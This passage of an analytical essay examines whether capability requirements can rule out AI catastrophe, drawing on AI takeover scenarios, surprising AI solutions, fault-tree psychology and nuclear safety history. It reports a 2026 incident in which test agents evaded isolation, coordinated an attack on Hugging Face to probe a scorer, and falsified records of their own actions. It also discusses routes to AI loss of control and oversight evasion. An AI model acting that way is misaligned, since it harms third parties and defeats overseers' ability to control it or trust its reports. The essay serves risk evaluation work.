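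The Dutch figure exaggerates how easy this would be. The German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities, so the deaths in Rotterdam were a small part of what it took to make the country surrender. An AI would need its own way of enforcing its demands in many countries, some with nuclear weapons. But the criticism holds whatever the exact ratio, because taking control is easier than killing everyone as long as people will give in before they are all dead, as they have many times in history.

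A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction. The commenter wrote that we might be unable to reason as a superhuman system would, but that critics should still begin by naming a strategy RAND had missed. The commenter also defended RAND's narrow focus on extinction and doubted that losing control to an AI would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons.

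The first part of this reply restates the argument that every route uses a finite set of abilities. A finite set could still be much larger than the three tools that RAND examined, and the commenter gives no reason to think it isn't. It is fair to ask for a counterexample to a proposed requirement, but the lack of one wouldn't be enough to declare a system safe.

The Observatory had described a route that RAND's analysis left out, in which the AI takes control first and causes extinction later. The description is rough, and the Observatory did not explain how the AI would take control. But if the route is possible, it counts against the third requirement, because an AI that people could no longer stop would not need to hide its plans from them. It might need to hide them earlier, while people could still switch it off.

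The commenter's doubt about nuclear weapons is partly justified, because the existing warheads can't reach everyone, whoever commands them. But a system that governs the world for centuries and can decide what people build may not be limited to today's stockpile.

### Changing the outcome from extinction to loss of control

RAND's requirements are for extinction, but most evaluators worry about much smaller catastrophes. An AI that could launch every nuclear weapon on Earth would not meet RAND's requirements if some people survived. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme risks starts at tens of thousands of deaths. An evaluator can't assume that a catastrophe of that size has the same requirements as extinction.

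Loss of control is yet another outcome, because it need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent form in which humanity loses its influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, though people might remain alive and prosperous. They point out that this need not begin with a disaster. People could gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back.

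The table compares what RAND's requirements would amount to for extinction and for two kinds of loss of control.

| RAND's requirement | Extinction | An AI takes control against resistance | People gradually hand over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | Not if extinction is a side effect | No | No |
| Control of physical systems | Some physical effect, perhaps through people | Enough power to stop people from taking control back | Whatever authority people give it |
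| Persuasion and concealment | Only if people could otherwise stop it | Probably, while people can still stop it | Perhaps persuasion, but no need to hide |
| Operating without human support | Yes, unless a process that needs no upkeep does the rest | No | No |

The first requirement that no longer applies is the objective of causing extinction, since an AI that wants to stay in control may have no interest in killing anyone. Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports on exercises in which participants advised an imaginary American president during a crisis. In RAND's description of the scenario, uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's digital infrastructure and undermine economies and armies "without known motives". The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence that such a crisis will happen, but its designers evidently didn't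 think that a loss of control required an AI that wanted everyone dead.

The fourth requirement is also unnecessary, although it seemed the most likely of the four to follow from extinction. An AI in control of a living population can have people maintain its power stations and data centres. It would need some way to get them to do this, such as force, payment or willing cooperation, but would not need to replace them with robots.

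Weaker versions of the other two requirements still apply. An AI that takes control needs power over something that matters to people and some way to keep them from reversing the result. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that current systems would have to improve to cause a loss of control: long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Two of these, hiding and access, resemble RAND's requirements. The others are not among RAND's requirements, but they would help a system that people are trying to stop. A system that people have chosen to depend on might not need to evade oversight or resist shutdown, because nobody would be trying to shut it down.

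The Observatory's route through control also limits what evaluators can conclude about extinction. Suppose they find that a system depends completely on human maintenance, and accept that any route to extinction would end with the system having to do without people. They still can't rule out extinction if the system could take control first, because it could then have people build the machines that would replace them.

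## What unexpected solutions by AI systems show

AI systems have already found many solutions that surprised their builders, so we can check the objection's two predictions against real cases. The first is that good searchers often find solutions nobody listed. The second is that some of these solutions work without something experts thought essential.

We can ask three questions about each case:

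1. Did experts foresee the route?
2. Were the abilities it used already known or listed?
3. Could experts understand it once they saw it?

If experts knew of the abilities but missed the route, a list of routes would have failed, but a list of capabilities might have worked. The third question matters because a red team can't use an idea it would reject as nonsense.

### An oscillator that became a radio

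Paul Layzell wanted to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the rate. He used an evolutionary algorithm to design it, a program that scores many candidate designs and recombines the best ones to make the next generation. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that the algorithm could connect ten transistors through programmable switches. A computer set the switches for each design, measured the real circuit's output and scored it. The best scores went to strong signals close to 25,000 cycles per second. Layzell also had to reward strong output that was only noise, because circuits hardly ever oscillated by chance and the algorithm needed early designs to improve on.

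Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Layzell had designed the score to pick out oscillators, but some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, and amplified those signals. The signals were stable enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

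The physics was familiar, and an oscilloscope was enough to show roughly what had happened. The circuits that worked as intended were harder to explain. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one, but the simulated circuit did not oscillate.

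Other circuits in these experiments depended on equipment that nobody would have considered part of the design. One worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure it was plugged in. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue that no practical simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect a circuit. A list of the channels open to an AI system has the same weakness, because it contains only the channels somebody thought of.

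The algorithm found an unlisted channel by trying designs on real hardware and keeping whatever scored well. It did no planning and had no information about radio, so the case is weak evidence about what superhuman planners can do. But it shows that a system doesn't need to be clever to find a channel its designers overlooked.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them. Their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later appeared in the journal PNAS.

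The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from human games and another AI agent could learn from it. Then they chose chess positions in which the idea behind each pattern mattered. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of these positions, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried a new set based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

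| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Correct answers these scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

Together, the four experts went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The study is reasonable evidence that experts can learn some of the program's ideas, but it doesn't measure precisely how much they learned.

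AlphaZero used the same pieces and legal moves as everyone else, and many of its ideas were partly familiar. In one position it advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move that left a weakness near the enemy king, then retreated the bishop, as people also do. The unusual part came in one of the continuations it had calculated, where it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop and went on developing its other pieces. The grandmaster who studied this idea found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles and in two of the four later ones.

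Another idea was harder to teach. AlphaZero chose moves that gained space and made its pieces active over moves that won back material, and it gave king safety less priority than people usually do. A grandmaster found its move in one of the first puzzles but rejected a similar move later. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans, unlike AlphaZero, learn to expect certain ideas to matter in certain positions.

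The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human players, because the researchers had already discarded the ones another AI agent could not learn.

### A conjecture that most experts probably believed

Suppose you place *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

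In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. It found ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, which nine mathematicians checked and discussed.

The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Find many shifts of length exactly 1 within some number system. Moving 3/5 to the right and 4/5 up is one such shift, because 3² + 4² = 5².
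2. Collect many points from the same number system. Each time a shift takes one point to another in the collection, those two points are exactly one unit apart.
3. Use number systems with more and more dimensions. In any fixed system, the number of useful shifts grows too slowly to disprove the conjecture. As the dimensions increase, though, the numbers of points and shifts can both grow exponentially, so the shifts keep pace with a fixed power of the number of points.
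4. Flatten the collection onto the plane. The shifts have length 1 in every coordinate, so the pairs stay one unit apart.

The proof mainly combines existing tools in a new way, though connecting them took some new mathematics. The third step requires an endless sequence of number systems that do not become too spread out as they grow, and mathematicians had already used such sequences to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to three earlier groups of researchers, "at least in retrospect". The new parts are the decision to let the number of dimensions grow without limit and two lemmas that turn the resulting number systems into sets of points with many unit distances.

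Experts understood the proof well enough to improve it. The model had used several prime numbers, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. Alon and colleagues call that part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle".

They also say that using number fields to look for counterexamples was not entirely new, but that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture was true. Trying small examples would not have revealed this construction. In one explicit version of the simplified proof, ε is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the proof guaranteed even 2*n* pairs.

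*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and working without internet access, arrived at the same central approach in a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. This suggests that one AI system can sometimes find what another has found, which would help a red team that uses AI. But the system's developers chose the problem after OpenAI's model had solved it, so the result doesn't show how often a second system would find a route that nobody yet knows exists.

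The conjecture covered every arrangement of points, including those nobody had drawn, and it turned out to be false. Mathematicians have also proved that the number of pairs can never exceed a constant times n^(4/3), so no AI system will find an arrangement that breaks that limit. When evaluators say that every route to a catastrophe needs a certain capability, their claim is usually more like the conjecture than the theorem, because it rests on people having failed to find a route without it.

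### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

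METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents gained nothing from this work because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

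The agents divided the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that started the message board ran low on computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with more resources.

METR found that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. A lone agent could not have run some of the experiments because they risked ending its own run. But the agents also interfered with one another, and METR is unsure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

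An invented example shows how much sharing alone can achieve. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of making all three, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is still only about one in 830,000. If the agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, so the group has about a 34% chance of making all three. Someone who tested a single agent would probably conclude that the attack was infeasible.

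### Whether OpenAI had listed or tested coordination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the company's list of dangerous capabilities when the attack happened. It says that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm, which is similar to the reply that every route uses a finite set of abilities. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists five more categories for further research: long-range autonomy, deliberately underperforming on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

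Offensive cyber skill was on both Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list and OpenAI's later one. OpenAI also warned in its framework that a model with both cyber skill and long-range autonomy might get past the safeguards meant to contain it. But none of OpenAI's eight categories names coordination among agents that the developer meant to keep apart. The nearest entry is "colluding with oversight models", which is listed as an example of undermining safeguards and concerns a model cooperating with the AI systems that monitor it.

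OpenAI's rules for choosing which capabilities to track make such a gap more likely. One condition is that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. A capability that is dangerous only through a route nobody has thought of can't meet that condition.

OpenAI had tested cooperation on a smaller scale, comparing single GPT-5.6 agents with authorised teams of four and sixteen, including on a security benchmark. The teams got stronger results in less time. But OpenAI says it discovered only while investigating the attack that agents without tools for cooperation had occasionally found ways to collaborate during training. It thinks they had generalised from other training in which OpenAI let agents work together.

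OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two days before the main attack, reported that the strongest GPT-5.6 models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. The attack doesn't directly contradict this finding, because a different internal model drove most of it, although GPT-5.6 agents took part. But the case shows how a result for one agent could mislead someone who applied it to hundreds working together.

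Others had anticipated parts of this. A year earlier, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested collusion among AI agents and warned that evaluating models individually might not capture it. In June, METR (2026) had reported a higher detected cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the collusion, because developers increasingly build agents to collaborate.

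OpenAI also had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed activity on a message board. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was, because the information had not reached them. Existing science was enough to understand what the agents were doing.

Investigators could explain most of the attack afterwards, but it took a lot of work. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small tests of falsification, but could not rule out cases it had missed. Experts may be able to understand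 a route and still never get an accurate account of it.

### The answers side by side

The circuits that became radios and the circuits that oscillated as intended have separate rows, because they give different answers.

| Case | Did experts foresee the route? | Were the abilities known or listed? | Could experts understand it once shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that received radio signals | No | Amplification was known, but nobody had counted radio reception among the things the circuits might do | Yes, after measuring them |
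| Circuits that oscillated without capacitors | They wanted an oscillator but did not foresee how it would work | Partly | Only partly |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Mostly not: grandmasters first found about a quarter of its moves | Yes, but AlphaZero combined and prioritised familiar ideas differently | Often, though not always |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | No, and perhaps most thought the conjecture true | Mostly, though connecting the tools took new mathematics | Yes, and they simplified it |
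| Attack on Hugging Face | Some had warned of collusion, but OpenAI did not expect it on this scale | Cyber skill was listed, and small authorised teams had been tested; unauthorised coordination had no category | Mostly, with gaps in the records |

In every row, experts missed the whole route or an important part of it. This supports the objection's claim that a good searcher will consider routes its evaluators have not.

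The cases are weaker evidence that evaluators don't know what every route requires. The radio circuits scored well without being oscillators, and the agents together did things that probably none of them could have done alone. But nobody seems to have argued carefully beforehand that either result was impossible. The unit distance conjecture is a better example, because specialists had studied it and many believed it. Even so, none of these cases involves a system getting around a safety requirement that evaluators had seriously defended.

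### New combinations and new abilities

AlphaZero's ideas and most of the mathematical proof were new combinations of known capabilities, like the unforeseen route {b, c, e} in the earlier lettered example. The radio was more like {b, g}, which needed a capability nobody had listed.

We could call the attack on Hugging Face a new combination of known abilities, because each agent could already write messages, follow instructions and look for software flaws. But what 700 agents can do together is not obvious from a test of one. An evaluator who defines "the system" as a single agent may correctly record a capability as missing even though the group has it.

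Whether something counts as a new ability depends partly on how broadly the list defines abilities. The International AI Safety Report lists delegating tasks among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and that entry would cover much of what the agents did. But testing whether one agent can delegate a task to another would not reveal what hundreds of agents can achieve.

A known ability can also be stronger than evaluators think. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that a misaligned system might be much better at using its abilities than evaluators are at bringing them out. A route that seems to need a new ability may therefore need only a known one at a higher level than evaluators measured.

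### What the choice of cases leaves out

These cases are well known because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI systems find unforeseen routes. For every circuit that became a radio, there may be thousands of evolved circuits that did what engineers expected or did nothing. Tens of thousands of agents took the cybersecurity test, and only about 1,200 used the message board.

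The same selection also favors cases that people can understand. Mathematicians could check the proof because a proof sets out its reasoning, and the AlphaZero study discarded ideas that another AI agent couldn't learn. A solution that nobody understood would be less likely to become a well-known example, and if it caused no visible harm, people might not notice it at all. Experts eventually understood most of these solutions, but that is weak evidence that they would understand most solutions in general.

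Most of these systems also weren't superhuman planners acting in the real world. AlphaZero plans better than any human, but only in board games. The model that disproved the conjecture needed only a correct proof, and didn't have to obtain equipment or deal with people trying to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did act in the real world, but they were often disorganised and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. A much better planner might find stranger routes, or simple ones might be enough.

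Understanding a route afterwards also doesn't show that anyone could have listed it beforehand, because checking one explanation is much easier than searching through everything that might matter. The explanation was simple once Bird and Layzell knew about the radio signals. To list that possibility in advance, they would have had to think of every object in the laboratory that might affect the circuit, including the soldering iron.

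In a fairer test, experts would list the routes they expect before the system starts, and researchers would then compare its solutions with those lists. The AlphaZero study came closest to this, because the grandmasters chose their moves in the first set of puzzles before seeing the program's. Their moves matched the program's about a quarter of the time, in positions that the researchers had picked to show ideas missing from human games.

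## What people leave out of lists, and whether the remainder can be estimated

Evaluators almost never have a complete list to compare theirs with, so they have to judge how much is missing. Psychologists have tested how well people judge this by removing part of a fairly full list and asking them how much was missing.

### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many of the delays each branch had caused.

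Some students saw a version without three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A student who fully accounted for the missing branches would have added their probability to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures used to calculate the last column below.

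| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it | Share of the missing probability they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

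In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only about 6. The students assigned most of the rest to the branches they could still see.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. When the same branches were removed from the tree, they noticed 41% of the missing probability and the students only 16%. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the shortened one. Even the mechanics, who repaired cars for a living, overlooked more than half of the missing probability.

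A second study found the same thing, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. This should worry evaluators, because a short list of routes could make the catastrophe seem less likely. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it mattered more, so how an evaluator divides a list can change how dangerous each part looks.

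Later researchers have accepted the effect and argued about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes. They may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by counting a broken starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Misplaced trust would be less of a problem for evaluators judging their own list than for an executive who reads it before approving a release.

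Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered another explanation in 2005. They argued that people start by giving every category on the page an equal share and then adjust too little. The original data fit this quite well in one comparison. With seven categories, an equal share is 14.3%, and the students gave "other" 55% of that. With four, an equal share is 25%, and the students in the first row gave "other" 56% of that. The students in the second row gave it 91% of an equal share, so equal shares can't fully explain the results. To the extent that Fox and Clemen are right, an estimate of what is missing depends partly on how many categories the list has.

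*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, though they still adjusted too little for omissions. Evaluators also spend far longer on a threat model than the students spent on a diagram. But someone who thought for a while could have remembered the ignition because cars are familiar machines, whereas nobody can remember a route that no one has ever described.

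### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with much higher stakes. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), prepared by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes it as the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. The study calculated the risk of an accident from the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. Beforehand, the government safety official Stephen Hanauer had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

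The team used fault trees together with event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch according to whether each safety system works. It studied two reactors in detail, extended the results to 100, and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Regulatory staff who reviewed the 1974 draft thought the accident probabilities were generally too pessimistic, but noted that the study had not addressed all of them.

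The NRC then asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the finished study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building such trees. They asked only that analysts show with reasonable assurance that any omitted contributions were small. An omission counted as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

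The reviewers could not agree whether the study met this standard. Some had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others concluded that sequences nobody had identified would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten or more. They pointed out that no important new sequence had appeared since the study came out, and that several hundred reactor-years of operation should have begun to reveal early signs of one. In dissent, the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence that the combined probability of all known and unknown sequences was much lower than experience alone could establish.

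Von Hippel had a point, because the operating record was too short to show whether the study's estimate was right. In 400 reactor-years, for example, there would be a 98% chance of no core melt if the estimate was right, and an 82% chance if sequences nobody had listed made the true rate ten times as high. The lack of early signs was better evidence, but only if people would have recognised such signs.

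Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed in part. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's figures were probably pessimistic and that, if they were optimistic, they were off by less than a factor of four.

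Slovic and colleagues point out that the study set its stated margins using a procedure that makes people overconfident in experiments, which is an independent reason to distrust those margins. They also describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

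In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that its peer review had been inadequate.

### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident developed like this:

1. The pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat.
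2. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped through it.
3. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed.
4. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because a misleading water level made them think the system was too full.
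5. Water no longer covered the whole core, and about half of it melted.

Engineers would call the Three Mile Island accident a small loss-of-coolant accident, brought on by a disturbance in normal operation and made much worse by human error. The Reactor Safety Study had identified all three kinds of event as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues noted this and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that, given the study's probabilities, people should have expected an accident like this within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had run.

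The study had not listed the exact sequence. The plant came from a different manufacturer than the two reactors the team examined in detail, and its relief valve opened more readily. The team had also paid more attention to operators who fail to act than to operators who misunderstand the situation and turn down a working safety system.

The early sign that some reviewers had looked for came in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was from the same manufacturer as the one at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. A year after the Davis-Besse incident, Lewis and colleagues wrote that any such signs had "so far escaped recognition",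 with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

The accident is therefore a poor example of something nobody could have thought of. A list of broad classes covered it, although a list of exact routes did not, but this did little good because nobody acted on it in time. This partly supports the case for capability lists, since a broad category can cover events that the people who wrote it never pictured in detail. But "human error" is so broad that an accident without it would have been surprising, and listing it did not help the operators work out which light to distrust.

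Every sequence that melts a reactor core, listed or not, requires something to prevent enough heat from leaving it. This held at Three Mile Island. Engineers had built emergency cooling to prevent that condition, and it might well have saved the core if the operators had left it alone, but the assumption that this protection would stay in place was wrong. Similarly, an evaluator can be right that every route needs a certain capability and still be wrong that the system will go on lacking it.

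Several layers of protection may not help if they can fail together. Slovic and colleagues report that a single fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. Lewis and colleagues used the same fire to illustrate how people can adapt during an accident. The Reactor Safety Study had left out this adaptability because it had no way to measure it. Operators improvised in both accidents, which helped at Browns Ferry but did great damage at Three Mile Island.

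Reactor failures, such as a stuck valve or a fire, happen at roughly the same rate whether or not engineers have written down the sequence of events. But an AI system that wanted to cause harm might prefer a route because its evaluators had not listed it.

### Theories nobody had conceived

An evaluator who rules out every known route and concludes that none is open is reasoning by elimination. Scientists do the same when they reject every rival theory they can think of and accept the one that is left. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this reasoning has a bad record in fundamental science. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they had thought of when the evidence gave equal support to one that nobody thought of until later. Stanford calls such theories *unconceived alternatives*.

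Heredity is one of Stanford's main cases. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, the parent's body shapes the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped both. When Darwin's cousin Francis Galton suggested a theory of this kind, Darwin apparently had trouble understanding it. Galton's theory is similar in this way to the sketch of the air conditioner, which an 11th-century observer could look at without seeing why it would work.

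Stanford's argument depends on two conditions. Today's searchers must be about as likely to overlook things as earlier ones were, and the possibilities must be too many or too strange for anyone to show that the list is complete. The philosopher Michael Devitt has challenged the first condition by arguing that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. The second condition fails in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, where a person can check every possible game and leave no alternative unconceived.

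The history gives us good reason to expect that evaluators have missed routes to catastrophe, but less reason to think that any of those routes would work. An alternative theory only has to fit the evidence, whereas a missed route has to work in practice, using only capabilities that the system has or can get. But the claim that every route needs a certain capability is also a kind of theory. If evaluators believe it only because they can't imagine an exception, they are in much the same position as Darwin.

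### When a failed search is evidence

Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger defend the opposite inference in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They prove that, under certain conditions, failing to find alternatives to a theory should make us more confident in it. A search is more likely to fail if there are few alternatives to find, so a failed search suggests that there are few, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be right. One of their motivations was string theory, which lacks direct experimental support but whose defenders point out that nobody has found a good alternative.

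The proof depends on several assumptions:

- We are unsure how many alternatives exist, and not already certain that there are infinitely many.
- A search is less likely to fail if there are more alternatives.
- The theory is more likely to be right if it has fewer alternatives.
- Once we know how many alternatives there are, learning that the search failed tells us nothing more about the theory.
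- How hard the problem is doesn't depend on how many alternatives there are.

These seem reasonable for a red team that has really tried. But they establish only that confidence should rise, and it might rise very little. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has no open route to some catastrophe. The red team then searches and finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would have found an open route, if there was one | Chance that there is no open route, after the search fails |
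|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 51% |

Stanford's history bears on the first column. If people usually miss the important possibilities in unfamiliar domains, a search by people belongs near the bottom of the table. The two arguments are compatible, and the evaluator has to find out which row applies.

A failed search also changes which kind of route is more likely to remain. Suppose the 50% chance of an open route is split equally between ordinary routes, which the red team would find 80% of the time, and routes that depend on facts nobody knows, which it would find 5% of the time. After the search fails, the chance of an open ordinary route drops from 25% to about 6%, while the chance of one that depends on unknown facts rises from 25% to about 30%. More searching by the same team would mostly reduce the remaining chance of an ordinary route.

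The strength of the evidence from a failed search also depends on how hard people looked. Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and about 80 years passed before an AI system found a better arrangement of points than he had thought possible. If most experts believed his conjecture, few of them may have spent much time trying to disprove it, and the 80 years were weaker evidence for it than they seemed. A red team paid to find a route around a requirement provides better evidence than experts who have never seen a reason to doubt it.

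### Counting the routes that turned up once

There is a statistical method that appears to measure how much a search has missed, using only what it found. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of finds

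Suppose a red team has succeeded 200 times at getting an AI system past its safeguards in a simulation. The team sorts the successes by route and finds that 12 routes appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next success will use a new route is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because we can treat any of the 200 successes as if it were the next one and check whether its route appears among the other 199. The route is missing only for the 12 successes whose routes were seen once, so a success picked at random has a 6% chance of being new compared with the others. The next success should have about the same chance of being new.

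If each success uses route *i* with probability pᵢ, then after *n* successes the expected number of routes seen exactly once is the sum over all routes of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by *n* gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that one success uses a route that none of the other n − 1 used. The sum includes routes nobody has seen, and the red team doesn't have to know how many there are.

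The 6% is the estimated chance that the next route to turn up will be new, not the proportion of routes that remain undiscovered. It could reflect 60 unseen routes that each have a 0.1% chance of turning up next, or 6,000 that each have a 0.001% chance. Because only 12 routes were seen once, chance alone could easily move the estimate by a few percentage points.

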